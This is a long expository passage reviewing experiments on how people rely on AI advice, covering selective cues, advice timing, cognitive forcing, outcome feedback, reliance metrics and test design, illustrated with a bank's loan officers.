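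In one study, participants had to type the characters shown in 60 distorted images, like those websites use to keep out bots. For each image, they chose whether to do it themselves or hand it to an AI, before seeing the AI's answer. The difficulty cue was the AI's confidence. The AI had trained on only some of the kinds of image and got half of the images right overall.

A second model predicted, from the participant's earlier choices, how likely they were to hand over the current image with the cue and without it. With r as that probability and p as the AI's chance of success, the program showed the cue when it would bring r closer to p by more than a set margin t:

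|r(without cue) − p| − |r(with cue) − p| > t.

For one image, the AI had an 85.4% chance of success. The model predicted a 34.9% chance that the participant would hand the image to the AI without the cue, and a 65.7% chance with it. The cue would narrow the gap between the AI's chance of success and the predicted chance of handing over the image from 50.5 percentage points to 19.7, so the program showed it, and the participant correctly chose the AI. Raising the margin t makes the program show fewer cues.

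The researchers built this model from the choices of 151 people who had seen cues at random, and it predicted up to 81.6% of choices correctly. They then tested the selective cues on 52 new participants. The fewer random cues people got, the less well they chose between themselves and the AI. With selective cues, the quality of their choices hardly changed as the number fell, and the difference between the two trends was significant (p = 0.007).

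The result supports leaving out unnecessary cues, but it doesn't show that selective cues raise joint accuracy. Fukuchi and Yamada counted a choice as good if the participant handed over an image the AI could solve or kept one it couldn't. This measure ignores whether the participant could solve the image. Participants solved 84.4% of the images they kept, so for many images it made no difference who did the task, and for some neither the participant nor the AI would have succeeded.

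The comparison is also limited because the researchers did not randomly assign people to the two methods. They had recruited the group with random cues earlier and used its choices to build the model. They excluded 99 of the 250 people recruited for that group, and 39 of the 91 recruited for the second, for failing questions about the instructions.

Predictions of misplaced reliance can be wrong. One participant had just seen the AI fail three times in a row and had begun to avoid it. The model still predicted, with a probability of about 96%, that this participant would hand the fifth image to the AI, so the program withheld the cue. The participant did not hand it over, although the AI would have read it correctly. A loan system that marks only the applications it predicts an officer will misjudge carries the same risk, and officers may also assume that unmarked applications are easy.

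## Timing the aid and giving feedback

A bank can also choose when its officers see the AI's advice. An officer who sees "refuse" before reading the file may look mainly for reasons to refuse. Psychologists call this anchoring, a pull towards the first answer a person sees. Asking officers to decide before they see the advice protects their initial judgement from anchoring, but takes more of their time.

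### Four orders of advice

| Order | What the officer does | Cost in time | Anchoring on the AI's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice at once | Reads the file with the AI's answer on the screen | Lowest, especially if the officer simply accepts the answer | Greatest risk |
| Own answer first | Records an answer, sees the advice and may revise | A full unaided decision on every case, then a second look | None in the first answer, though the officer may cling to it |
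| Advice on request | Reads the file and asks for advice if it seems necessary | Extra time only when the officer asks | Little before the request, but an officer who is confident and wrong may never ask |
| Advice only when predicted to help | Records an answer, after which a program decides whether to show the advice | A full unaided decision on every case, but fewer second looks | None in the first answer, and fewer occasions to copy the AI |

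Few studies have tested advice that people request or advice that a system decides to offer based on a prediction. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, classified the 370 results in Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis by when people received the advice. In 236 results, people saw the advice from the start, and in 114 they answered before seeing it. People could ask for advice in only 8, a system decided when to offer it in 4, and it appeared after a fixed delay in the remaining 8.

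Some evidence favours having people answer before they see the AI's advice. *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (Noti and Chen, 2022) describes an earlier experiment in which people estimated the risk that defendants would break the terms of their pretrial release. Participants were most accurate when they made their own estimate before seeing the AI's. But in 36% of cases, the participant's first estimate was better than the AI's, and in about a third of those, seeing the AI's estimate made the final one worse.

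Answering first also doesn't prevent anchoring over a long series of cases. In Noti and Chen's experiment, participants who never saw the AI's estimates put the risk at zero in 10.5% of cases. The AI never estimated zero, and participants who saw its estimate after every case almost stopped estimating zero themselves. People's estimates of zero had been more accurate than their other estimates, so the advice discouraged them from using knowledge the AI lacked.

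The extra time can be substantial. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) found that people answering LSAT questions spent more than half their total time on their first answer, before seeing the AI's advice. An interface can save some of this time by asking for a first answer only when the person seems more likely than the AI to be right, as in Ma and colleagues' experiment.

### Cognitive forcing

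Answering first is one form of cognitive forcing, which adds a step that makes people think before they can accept the advice. Other forms make them wait for the recommendation or ask for it. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) found that cognitive forcing significantly reduced overreliance on a simulated AI compared with simply showing explanations.

Buçinca and colleagues found that people performed better with designs they trusted and liked less. A bank that chose the interface its officers preferred could therefore end up with worse decisions. Cognitive forcing helped people with a high need for cognition more than others, so it may do least for the officers who are least inclined to check the advice.

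Reducing overreliance improves accuracy only if people don't also reject too much good advice. Bo and colleagues measured both effects with 400 online participants. Each participant answered two difficult LSAT questions and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two photographed jars, first alone and then with advice from GPT-4o. One group saw the advice unchanged. The researchers altered it for the others in one of three ways:

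- They added a disclaimer that reminded people to verify the information.
- They highlighted words in red if the model had given them a low probability.
- They left the answer unstated, so that people had to work it out from the argument or calculation.

The table shows how often people switched to the advice, in per cent, on LSAT questions where their first answer differed from it.

| Form of the advice | Switched to right advice | Switched to wrong advice |
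|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 66 | 56 |
| With a disclaimer | 71 | 44 |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52 | 38 |
| With the answer unstated | 58 | 37 |

Highlighting and leaving the answer unstated each significantly reduced overreliance. Both may also have increased underreliance, since people switched to right advice less often, but those differences were not significant. Only the disclaimer had better figures for both overreliance and underreliance. It significantly raised the ratio between them (p = 0.04) and took people hardly any extra time. But each participant saw it only four times, and Bo and colleagues warn that users may learn to ignore a message that never changes.

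None of the three changes significantly affected accuracy. One reason is that each LSAT question had five options and people working alone got only 36% right, so someone could reject wrong advice and still keep a different wrong answer. Bo and colleagues count that as avoiding overreliance.

The unstated answer could do little for accuracy, according to a rough calculation that assumes people respond to advice in the same way whether their first answer was right or wrong. The researchers made half of the advice wrong. At that rate, in 100 questions, people would keep about 3.4 more right answers when the advice was wrong and miss about 2.6 more that right advice could have given them, for a net gain of less than one. If 80% of the advice were right, they would keep 1.4 more right answers and miss 4.1 more, so accuracy would fall.

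This trade-off was clearer in the jar task. When the final calculation was missing, people moved towards bad advice in 57% of cases, compared with 85% for people who saw the complete version, but they also moved towards good advice in 67% of cases, compared with 91%. Relative to the time they took on their first estimate, they spent nearly twice as long on the advice as people who saw the complete version.

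### Showing advice only when it is likely to help

Noti and Chen tried to avoid this trade-off by withholding advice when it would do harm. Their method resembles Fukuchi and Yamada's selective cues, but it uses the person's own answer to the current case and withholds the AI's answer itself.

Researchers trained a program to predict when the AI's estimate of a defendant's risk would be more accurate than a person's. They used 6,250 estimates that 250 people had made without AI, along with the defendants' details and the AI's own estimates. The AI had been more accurate in about a third of these cases. When a person made a new estimate, the program could then show the AI's figure only if it predicted that the AI was closer to the truth.

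In the main experiment, 1,096 online participants each estimated the risk for 50 defendants. They always gave their own estimate first. One group never saw the AI's figure, and another saw it after every estimate. Of the other three groups, one saw it in a random selection of cases, one when the program recommended showing it, and one exactly when the AI was more accurate. The last condition requires knowing the outcome in advance, so it only shows how much a perfect program could achieve.

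With y as 1 if the defendant broke the terms and 0 otherwise, and ŷ as the estimated risk, the researchers scored each estimate in two ways:

linear score = 1 − |y − ŷ|, quadratic score = 1 − (y − ŷ)².

An estimate of 30% for a defendant who broke the terms gets 0.30 on the linear score and 0.51 on the quadratic one. The researchers also counted estimates above 30% as "high risk" ratings, which gives two error rates.

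| When people saw the AI's estimate | Linear score | Quadratic score | Rated high risk among those who kept the terms | Rated low risk among those who broke them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.560 | 0.719 | 53% | 36% |
| After every estimate | 0.578 | 0.770 | 38% | 42% |
| In random cases | 0.578 | 0.755 | 39% | 44% |
| When the program recommended it | 0.622 | 0.781 | 23% | 51% |
| Exactly when it was more accurate | 0.653 | 0.825 | 20% | 38% |

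People did significantly better when the program chose when to show the AI's advice than when they saw it after every estimate, although the program showed it in only 37% of cases. With the program choosing, they beat the AI alone on the linear score, where it got about 0.60, but scored below it on the quadratic score, where it got about 0.80. The program was right to show or withhold advice in 74% of cases. Never showing advice would have been right in about 62%, so the program still had much room for improvement.

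The scores don't show that the kind of error changed. With the program, people rated far fewer defendants who kept to the terms as high risk than they did with constant advice, but they missed more of those who broke them. About 33% of defendants broke the terms, which implies that people rated roughly 68% of defendants correctly with the program and 61% with constant advice. Rating everyone low risk would have been correct for 67%. Whether the program improves decisions therefore depends on how a court weighs needless detention against a missed violation.

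People also seemed to take advice more seriously when they saw it less often. In the group that saw it in random cases, those who received less of it accepted it more readily. People accepted the AI's exact figure in 74% of the cases where the program showed it, compared with 31% when they saw it every time. The program may have picked cases where the figure was more convincing, so the rarity of the advice may not explain the whole gap.

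A bank could train a similar program on the unaided decisions it collected to estimate the accuracy ceiling. Officers would still have to decide every application themselves first, so the program would save them only the second look.

### Explanations that depend on the user's trust

An interface can also keep showing the advice but vary the explanation. Officers who dismiss good advice because they distrust the AI may need reasons to accept it, while those who trust the AI too much may need reasons to doubt it. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) tested this idea on lay people answering science questions and doctors diagnosing patients from descriptions of symptoms.

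Participants worked through 30 cases, mostly with a simulated AI. In each case, they answered alone, saw the AI's answer and confidence, made a final decision and learned the correct answer. They then rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. Each condition had 30 lay people or 20 doctors.

Trust strongly predicted whether doctors accepted the AI's diagnoses. When doctors disagreed with the AI at first, they accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses if their trust was high and 8% if it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses if their trust was low and 40% otherwise.

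Srinivasan and Thomason therefore showed a supporting explanation, which gave reasons for the AI's answer, when trust was 4 or lower. When trust was above 8, they showed a counter-explanation, which gave reasons why the answer might be wrong. The table compares each approach with showing only the AI's answer and confidence. The ranges cover the diagnosis task and two versions of the science task, one with a calibrated AI and one with an overconfident AI. Inappropriate reliance is the sum of the overreliance and underreliance rates.

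| Explanation | Error it targets | Inappropriate reliance | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting, at low trust | Underreliance down 13–31% | Down 9–38% | Up 10–19% |
| Counter, at high trust | Overreliance down 10–23% | Down 19–36% | Up 8–20% |

The most favourable figures, the 38% drop in inappropriate reliance and the 20% rise in accuracy, come from different experiments. Both cover only cases where the person's trust was low or high and the person and the AI had disagreed. The gain over a whole session was smaller because people saw the same display as the comparison group in all other cases.

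Showing the explanations all the time worked less well. Doctors who saw a supporting explanation in every case became less accurate. People did better when the researchers combined both kinds of explanation in one session, showing each at its own trust level, than when they used only one kind.

The approach also seemed to work with a real AI. Srinivasan and Thomason gave 60 people advice from Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model from Meta, on the science questions. At moments of low or high trust, accuracy was 67.8% with the matching explanations and 58.4% without them. With the explanations, underreliance at low trust was 44% instead of 65%, and overreliance at high trust was 42% instead of 56%.

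Some of the benefit may have come from slowing people down, because participants who received a supporting explanation had to wait 15 seconds before deciding. In a separate test, a forced 10-second pause when trust was high reduced overreliance without any explanation. When trust was low, a 10-second message that the AI was "thinking", shown before its answer appeared, did not reduce underreliance. A pause may therefore be a simple substitute for a counter-explanation when people trust the AI highly, but those who distrust it seem to need more than extra time.

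Random assignment doesn't guarantee that low-trust moments are comparable across groups. Each explanation can change a person's trust in later cases, so these moments may involve different people and cases in each group. Comparing whole sessions avoids this problem and gives the figure a bank would need.

The method would be even harder to use at work. The researchers tried to infer trust from how accurate the AI and the person had recently been, but none of their methods identified moments of low or high trust well. A bank would therefore have to interrupt officers after every application to ask them to rate their trust. The participants also learned the right answer each time, so their trust followed the AI's performance. Loan officers rarely find out so soon whether a decision was right.

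### Six aids for choosing a meal

Chen, Luo and Sra (2025), in *Engaging with AI*, delayed the aid instead, so that it arrived after the AI's answer. They asked 108 people without medical expertise to pick the better of two photographed meals for someone with type 2 diabetes. For each of 20 pairs, participants chose alone, chose again after seeing the AI's answer, and made a final choice after seeing one of six aids:

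- written reasons
- labels on the foods in the photographs
- confidence figures for the AI and for the participant
- a request to enter their own estimates of both confidence levels
- questions about how the meals affect blood sugar
- a chart comparing the participant's past accuracy with the AI's

The counts for the step from the first choice to the AI's answer show how people used the advice on its own.

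| Participant's choice | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Right at first and kept | 1,131 | 109 |
| Right at first, then changed | 62 | 94 |
| Wrong at first, then changed | 200 | 19 |
| Wrong at first and kept | 281 | 264 |

Underreliance on the AI led to more wrong answers than overreliance, though Chen and colleagues stress overreliance. People who had chosen the wrong meal rejected right advice in 281 of 481 cases (58%), while people who had chosen the right meal switched to follow wrong advice in 94 of 203 cases (46%). Overall, the AI was right 77.5% of the time, but seeing its answer raised people's accuracy only from about 65% to 68%. These participants needed help recognising good advice at least as much as they needed warnings about bad advice.

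The paper is inconsistent about which aids provided that help. According to its summary, written reasons, confidence figures and the performance chart improved accuracy. In its detailed results, accuracy rose significantly with the labelled photographs (p = 0.018) and confidence figures (p = 0.004), but the result for the chart was only borderline (p = 0.092). Confidence figures also improved the balance between following right advice and rejecting wrong advice. The paper's passages conflict on whether the questions about the meals improved or worsened this balance.

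Only the result for confidence figures is consistent, and even that may not carry over to a working system. To estimate a participant's chance of being right on a new pair, the researchers gave a language model the participant's past choices and the correct answer to the new pair, which no real interface would have. Only 18 participants used each aid. Nobody got a third chance to choose without an aid, so some of the change may come from looking at the photographs again.

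### Outcome feedback

Even a well-timed aid may do little for people who have no way to learn when to believe it. Outcome feedback, which tells people the correct answer after each decision, makes this learning possible. For example, an officer who finds out that the AI was wrong about several self-employed applicants can start to notice what its explanations had in common in those cases.

Berger, Burton and colleagues re-examined the 74 studies in the meta-analysis and found that only ten gave outcome feedback during the main task. The typical study had a single session of about 30 cases and no practice. Another review they cite found feedback in only 6 of 124 studies. The disappointing average in the meta-analysis may therefore describe people who are new to an AI and never find out how good it is.

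The researchers then compared studies with and without feedback. For each group, they used the standardised difference, g, between the joint result and the better of the two results that the person and the AI achieved alone. A positive g means complementarity. The table gives 95% intervals in brackets.

| Results included | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) |
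| With explanations | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) |
| Without explanations | −0.14 (−0.40 to 0.10) | −0.02 (−0.41 to 0.28) |

When people received explanations but no feedback, they and the AI together did clearly worse than the better of the two alone. When people received both, the combination tended to do better than either alone, but the interval includes zero and the estimate rests on only 24 results. The difference between explanations with and without feedback was 0.60, with an interval from 0 to 0.94. Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations help only when feedback lets people learn how reliable the AI is.

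### Why the comparison doesn't establish cause

None of the 74 studies varied feedback while keeping everything else the same. Researchers who gave feedback may also have chosen different tasks, participants or AIs, and any of these could explain the better results.

Bansal and colleagues' experiment shows how this could happen. It supplied three of the seven tasks in the studies that offered both explanations and feedback. People and the AI were about equally accurate on those three tasks, which makes complementarity easier to achieve with or without feedback. All participants received feedback, but the explanations brought no significant gain. Marusich and colleagues later tested persuasive explanations, also with feedback after every decision, and found no significant gain either.

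Berger and colleagues checked whether other features of the studies could explain the pattern by adding each one to the analysis alongside feedback. The direction of the results stayed the same, which makes some alternative explanations less likely. The check can't rule out features that nobody recorded. It also can't rule out several features that occur together, because too few studies gave feedback to separate them reliably.

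The average may also understate how much feedback can help, because most studies report accuracy over the whole session, including the early cases, before people have had time to learn. Berger and colleagues had case-by-case data for three studies and found that people moved towards the better-performing AI over time only when they had informative signals.

An experiment could settle the question by randomly assigning people to four groups that judge the same cases with the same AI. Two groups would see only its answer, one with feedback and one without. The other two would also see an explanation, again with and without feedback. After a learning phase, all four would judge new cases without feedback. The effect of feedback on the value of explanations is then

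(explanation − answer only, with feedback) − (explanation − answer only, without feedback).

Suppose that, without feedback, joint accuracy is 78% when people see only the AI's answer and 77% when they also see an explanation. With feedback, the figures are 80% and 84%. The explanation lowers accuracy by one point without feedback and raises it by four with feedback, so feedback improves the explanation's effect by five points. Comparing only the two explanation groups would give seven points, but two of those are a gain that feedback also produces with the answer alone. Adding two groups that work without AI, one with feedback and one without, would show whether people had learned about the AI or just become better at the task.

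Even a clear result would not transfer directly to lending. Berger and colleagues point out that people learn little from late or unreliable feedback, and a bank may wait years to find out whether a borrower repays. It never finds out whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. Officers could practise on old applications with known outcomes, but the bank would have granted all of these. Officers could learn from them to recognise when an "approve" was a mistake, but would learn much less about wrong refusals.

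## Testing an aid and reading the result

A bank that has chosen an aid and decided when to show it still has to test whether its officers decide better with it. If the test is poorly planned, the bank may attribute to the aid a gain that came from the AI itself. Even in a well-planned test, average accuracy can rise while officers get worse at catching the AI's errors.

### Planning the test

The bank can plan its test in six steps:

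1. Compare four conditions on the same kind of cases: officers alone, the AI alone, officers with prediction-only advice, and officers with the advice plus the aid. Assign officers to the groups at random.
2. Choose cases on which the AI is wrong as often as it is in practice, or correct for the difference afterwards.
3. Where possible, record each officer's own answer before showing the advice.
4. Reward correct decisions, so that officers have a reason to check the advice.
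5. Register the main comparison and the rules for excluding participants before collecting any data.
6. Calculate the number of participants from the smallest gain that would justify the aid.

The AI-alone figure needs no participants. The unaided officers' answers also allow a comparison with the hybrid confirmation tree.

The second step involves a trade-off. If the AI is right 80% of the time, an officer who judges 20 applications sees about four wrong answers, too few to measure how well the officer resists them. Researchers therefore often include extra errors. In a 2023 experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, 200 online participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice from an AI that was right 86% of the time. The researchers gave each participant 16 reviews, chosen so that the advice was wrong on eight. Someone who accepted every answer would have scored 50%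 in the experiment but about 86% in practice, so the experiment's joint accuracy doesn't apply to a working system. To estimate accuracy in practice, the bank would have to weight the results for right and wrong advice by how often each occurs.

Drawing the cases from a large pool also helps, because a few odd cases are then unlikely to determine the result. Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, gave each participant 20 cases picked at random from 360.

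Asking people for a first answer can change how they respond to the advice, so Schemmer and colleagues suggest training a model on unaided decisions and using it to predict what each person would have answered without the advice. This is also only an approximation. If the bank's software will show the advice immediately, the bank should include a group that sees it immediately, even though it can measure less about that group.

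Registering the analysis in advance matters because the same data can support different conclusions. Schemmer and colleagues gave all participants advice and showed half of them highlighted words as well. Final accuracy was 56.3% with the highlights and 53.9% without, which was not a significant difference. But compared with their first answers, participants gained 2.5 percentage points with the highlights and lost 1.6 without them, a significant difference (p = 0.02). Both comparisons are defensible, so a researcher who chooses between them after seeing the data can pick the one that gives the preferred result.

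For the last step, a standard formula gives the number of participants per group:

n = 15.7 × (s/δ)²,

where s is the standard deviation of participants' accuracy and δ is the smallest gain that matters. The factor 15.7 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of δ at the 5% significance level. If accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points and the bank cares about gains of two points or more, it needs about 390 people per group.

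Few studies are large enough to detect small gains. In Haag's meta-analysis, the average benefit of adding an explanation was 0.09 standard deviations, and detecting an effect of that size would take about 1,940 people per group. The average study in the review by Raees and Papangelis had 309 participants. A study of that size with two equal groups would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.32 standard deviations, more than three times the average benefit Haag found. A non-significant result from such a study is therefore weak evidence that an aid has no benefit.

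### Two measures of reliance

Joint accuracy shows whether decisions improved but not how. Schemmer and colleagues separate the two ways an aid can help by measuring two rates, using only cases where either the person's first answer or the AI's answer was correct, but not both.

The correction rate, which they call relative AI reliance, covers cases in which the person was wrong at first and the AI was right:

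correction rate = wrong first answers changed to the right one / all wrong first answers followed by right advice.

The resistance rate, which they call relative self-reliance, covers cases in which the person was right at first and the AI was wrong:

resistance rate = right first answers kept / all right first answers followed by wrong advice.

In the opening example of 100 loan applications, only the AI was right in 20 cases and only the officer was right in 10. With prediction-only advice, the officer adopted the AI's answer in 15 of the 20 (75%) and kept their own correct answer in 6 of the 10 (60%). The table compares these rates with those for the two aids in that example. It also shows agreement, the share of all 100 final decisions that match the AI's answer.

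| What the officer sees | Correction rate | Resistance rate | Agreement with the AI | Joint accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction-only advice | 75% | 60% | 89% | 81% |
| Persuasive explanation | 90% | 10% | 97% | 79% |
| Aid that helps tell right advice from wrong | 85% | 70% | 90% | 84% |

Agreement can't replace the two rates, because it is almost the same for prediction-only advice and the useful aid, and highest for the harmful explanation. Most of the agreement comes from the 70 cases in which the officer and the AI independently gave the same answer.

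Reported trust is no better as a substitute. In the hotel-review experiment, highlights raised the correction rate from 30% to 39%, a difference at the threshold of statistical significance, and left the resistance rate at about 70%. Average trust in the AI was 4.4 or 4.5 on a seven-point scale in both groups, so a trust survey would not have shown the change. Schemmer and colleagues also found that people who trusted the AI more had a higher correction rate and a lower resistance rate. So if an aid raises trust, the bank can't tell from the survey whether decisions will get better or worse.

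The two rates also give the numbers of right and wrong overrides, which determine whether the officer does better than the AI would alone. With prediction-only advice, 0.6 × 10 = 6 overrides were right and (1 − 0.75) × 20 = 5 were wrong.

### One officer, three overreliance rates

Researchers have not agreed on how to measure reliance. Raees and Papangelis searched the literature from 2018 to the end of 2025 and kept 22 studies, all with at least one objective measure of appropriate reliance. Ten used the traditional view of overreliance, ten used Schemmer and colleagues' approach, and two used a "dominance" view, which classifies the AI's influence on each decision as beneficial or harmful.

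The studies varied more in which individual measures they reported. Sixteen reported the accuracy of final decisions, 13 a rate of overreliance and only eight a rate of underreliance. Ten reported the correction rate and nine the resistance rate. Eight reported agreement with the AI, and eight how often people switched to its answer. Twenty also collected ratings such as trust, confidence or usefulness.

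These choices can change a result completely. Take the officer with prediction-only advice, who gave up four right answers because of wrong advice:

| How to calculate overreliance | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all disagreements | 4 of 30 | 13% |
| Share of right first answers followed by wrong advice | 4 of 10 | 40% |
| Share of all wrong advice | 14 of 20 | 70% |

The first formula appears in Raees and Papangelis's list of definitions, and the second is one minus the resistance rate. The third follows the traditional view and includes the ten cases in which the officer had already made the same mistake as the AI. A reader who compares 13% in one paper with 70% in another might conclude that one interface is far more dangerous, even though the officers behaved identically.

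Researchers could avoid the problem by publishing the counts behind their rates. The first answer, the advice and the final answer can each be right or wrong, which makes eight combinations. Anyone can calculate whichever rate they need from the number of cases in each combination.

### When the AI is better than its users

If an AI is much more accurate than its users, blind acceptance can look like an improvement. The experiment described earlier on the fat content of meals, from *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020), had 102 online participants. People were right 46% of the time alone and 72% of the time with advice from a simulated AI that was right 75% of the time.

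Participants could have gained the 26 points without judging the advice. Someone who copied the AI's answer in a random 90% of cases and answered the rest alone would also score about 72%, and someone who copied every answer would score 75%. Participants who saw explanations were right about 80% of the time when the AI was right and 48% to 63% of the time when it was wrong, depending on the explanation. They weren't copying blindly, but they lost about as many points by rejecting a fifth or so of the right answers as they gained by rejecting wrong ones.

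The gain from adding explanations to prediction-only advice, from 68% to 74%, is less certain than its p-value of 0.02 suggests. The prediction-only group had only 19 people. The test also appears to have treated about 2,000 answers from 84 people as independent, although answers from the same person tend to be similar.

### Substitute tasks and user preferences

Testing real decisions is expensive, so researchers sometimes use a proxy task. In the most common one, people predict what the AI will answer. Researchers assume that those who understand the AI will also use its advice well.

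Buçinca and colleagues tested this assumption in both kinds of experiment, using the same meals and two types of explanation. One type showed four similar meals, and the other listed the main ingredients the AI had recognised. In the proxy experiment, 183 people saw the true fat content and the explanation, and predicted the AI's decision. In the other experiment, people judged the fat content themselves while seeing the AI's recommendation.

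| | Similar plates | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy task: correct predictions of the AI's decision | 64% | 64% |
| Proxy task: preferred this AI | 62% | 38% |
| Real decisions: preferred this AI | 37% | 63% |
| Real decisions: accuracy when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Real decisions: accuracy when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

A designer who looked only at proxy accuracy would have found no difference between the explanations. But when people made real decisions and the AI's advice was wrong, they were 15 percentage points more accurate if they saw similar plates than if they saw a list of ingredients. They still preferred the list and trusted it more. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that the proxy task forces people to study the explanation, whereas someone making a real decision can ignore it.

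Watching users closely can have a similar effect. When the researchers asked 11 people to think aloud while making real decisions, eight preferred the similar plates, as in the proxy task. Talking through each decision may have made them pay more attention to the explanations than they otherwise would. A bank that interviews a few officers while they try a new screen can learn what confuses them, but not how they will use the screen in their normal work.

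Liu and colleagues found the same gap between preference and performance. In two of their tasks, some participants could change details about a defendant and see how the AI's prediction changed. They were more likely than participants with fixed explanations to call the AI's help useful, but their decisions were no more accurate.

### Cases unlike the training data

Researchers usually split one dataset at random, train the AI on one part and test it on the other. The test cases then resemble the training cases, so the test overstates how well the AI will do on cases that differ from them. A bank's applicants, for example, may change after the AI is trained if the bank starts lending to younger people.

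Liu and colleagues simulated such a change. For two tasks about defendants, they trained the AI only on older people and tested it on both older and younger ones, with the cutoff at age 25 or 26. For a third task, guessing professions from short biographies, they trained it on longer texts and tested it on both longer and shorter ones. Each task had 1,296 online participants, who judged ten cases like those in the AI's training data and ten unlike them. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

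| Task | Familiar cases: people alone | Familiar cases: AI alone | Unfamiliar cases: people alone | Unfamiliar cases: AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking the terms of pretrial release | 60.9 | 68.4 | 55.9 | 55.0 |
| Reoffending within two years | 60.0 | 65.5 | 54.5 | 56.1 |
| Profession from a biography | 63.5 | 84.1 | 68.4 | 76.6 |

On familiar cases, every group of participants was significantly less accurate than the AI in all three tasks, whatever help the group received. On unfamiliar cases, the difference disappeared in the two tasks about defendants and shrank in the third, so an experiment with only familiar cases would have underestimated what people contribute when circumstances change. But the gap narrowed largely because the AI became less accurate, and no group significantly outperformed it on unfamiliar cases. The results therefore don't show that people and AI do well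 together on such cases.

The gap also closed for different reasons in the two tasks. In the pretrial task, people followed the AI's wrong answers less often on the unfamiliar cases. In the biography task, they were no better at rejecting wrong answers but accepted more of the right ones. The bank should therefore report how often people follow the AI when it is right and how often they follow it when it is wrong, with separate figures for familiar and unfamiliar applicants.

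### Long sessions and low stakes

In many experiments, participants make 20 to 50 similar decisions in a row. *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?* (Zhang, Tong and colleagues, 2023) examined whether this repetition makes people careless. The 47 participants guessed professions from 50 biographies. The AI was wrong once in every block of five, which let the researchers track overreliance from block to block.

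According to the study's statistical model, people who did everything in one session accepted about 47% of the wrong answers in the first block and 60% in the last. Their time per biography fell from about 24 seconds to 10.

If long sessions cause this, short ones should prevent it. The researchers had other participants do only five biographies at a time, with at least an hour between sessions, but this did not clearly reduce overreliance. People who also saw highlighted words accepted more wrong answers as the series went on, as in the single session, while those without highlights accepted slightly fewer. With about a dozen people in each group, these results are uncertain. Participants complained about the number of sessions, so the short ones may have been just as tiring. Or people may come to trust an AI more with use, however the work is arranged.

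The right length for a test depends on the job. A loan officer who handles dozens of applications a day may behave like participants near the end of a long session, while a doctor who consults an AI once a week may not. Researchers can see whether an aid keeps working by spreading the AI's errors evenly over the test and reporting early and late decisions separately.

The larger bonus in the maze experiments reduced overreliance, so tests with tiny rewards may exaggerate how much people overrely on an aid when they must answer for their decisions. But higher stakes don't guarantee careful checking. Buçinca and colleagues cite evidence that people avoid effortful thinking even in medical diagnosis. The bank's best option is to test its own officers and base the reward on what each kind of mistake costs the bank.

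### Judging a mixed result

Suppose a bank tests an explanation with 400 people per group and gets these invented results:

| Condition | Joint accuracy | Correction rate | Resistance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officers alone | 70% | – | – |
| AI alone | 80% | – | – |
| Prediction-only advice | 81% | 75% | 60% |
| Advice and explanation | 83% | 95% | 40% |

The explanation adds two percentage points to joint accuracy. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, the 95% confidence interval for the gain is about 0.6 to 3.4 points, so the gain is unlikely to be due to chance. But officers now give up a right answer in 60% of the cases where wrong advice contradicts it, up from 40%.

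The gain depends on how often the AI is right. As in the opening example, officers alone are wrong on 25% of the cases the AI gets right, and right on 50% of the cases it gets wrong. If q is the AI's accuracy, the explanation changes joint accuracy by

q × 0.25 × 0.20 − (1 − q) × 0.50 × 0.20.

The first term is the gain from a 20-point higher correction rate, and the second is the loss from a 20-point lower resistance rate. At q = 0.8, the explanation adds four right decisions per 100 applications and removes two. The effects cancel out when q is two thirds.

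| Accuracy of the AI | Prediction-only advice | Advice and explanation | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 87.4% | 90.9% | +3.5 |
| 80% | 81.0% | 83.0% | +2.0 |
| 70% | 74.6% | 75.1% | +0.5 |
| 60% | 68.3% | 67.3% | −1.0 |

In Liu and colleagues' pretrial task, the AI was about 13 percentage points less accurate on unfamiliar defendants. A drop of that size would lower the accuracy of the bank's AI from 80% to about 67% and eliminate the benefit of the explanation.

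The calculation assumes that both rates stay the same as the AI's accuracy changes. Officers who notice more errors may become warier, which would raise the resistance rate and lower the correction rate. If the AI's accuracy changes much, the bank should measure the rates again.

An explanation that prevents more mistakes than it causes can still lose the bank money if the mistakes it causes are more expensive. At 80%, the explanation prevents two mistakes for every one it causes. If the mistakes it causes are mostly loans to people who default, and those it prevents are mostly refusals of sound borrowers, the bank loses money once a default costs more than twice as much as a lost customer.

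An AI that is right 80% of the time overall can also be much more accurate for one group than another. It might be right about 85% of salaried applicants, who make up four fifths of all applicants, and only 60% of self-employed ones. If officers respond to the explanation in the same way for both groups, it adds about 2.8 points for salaried applicants and subtracts one point for the self-employed. The bank would then do better to show the explanation only for salaried applicants.
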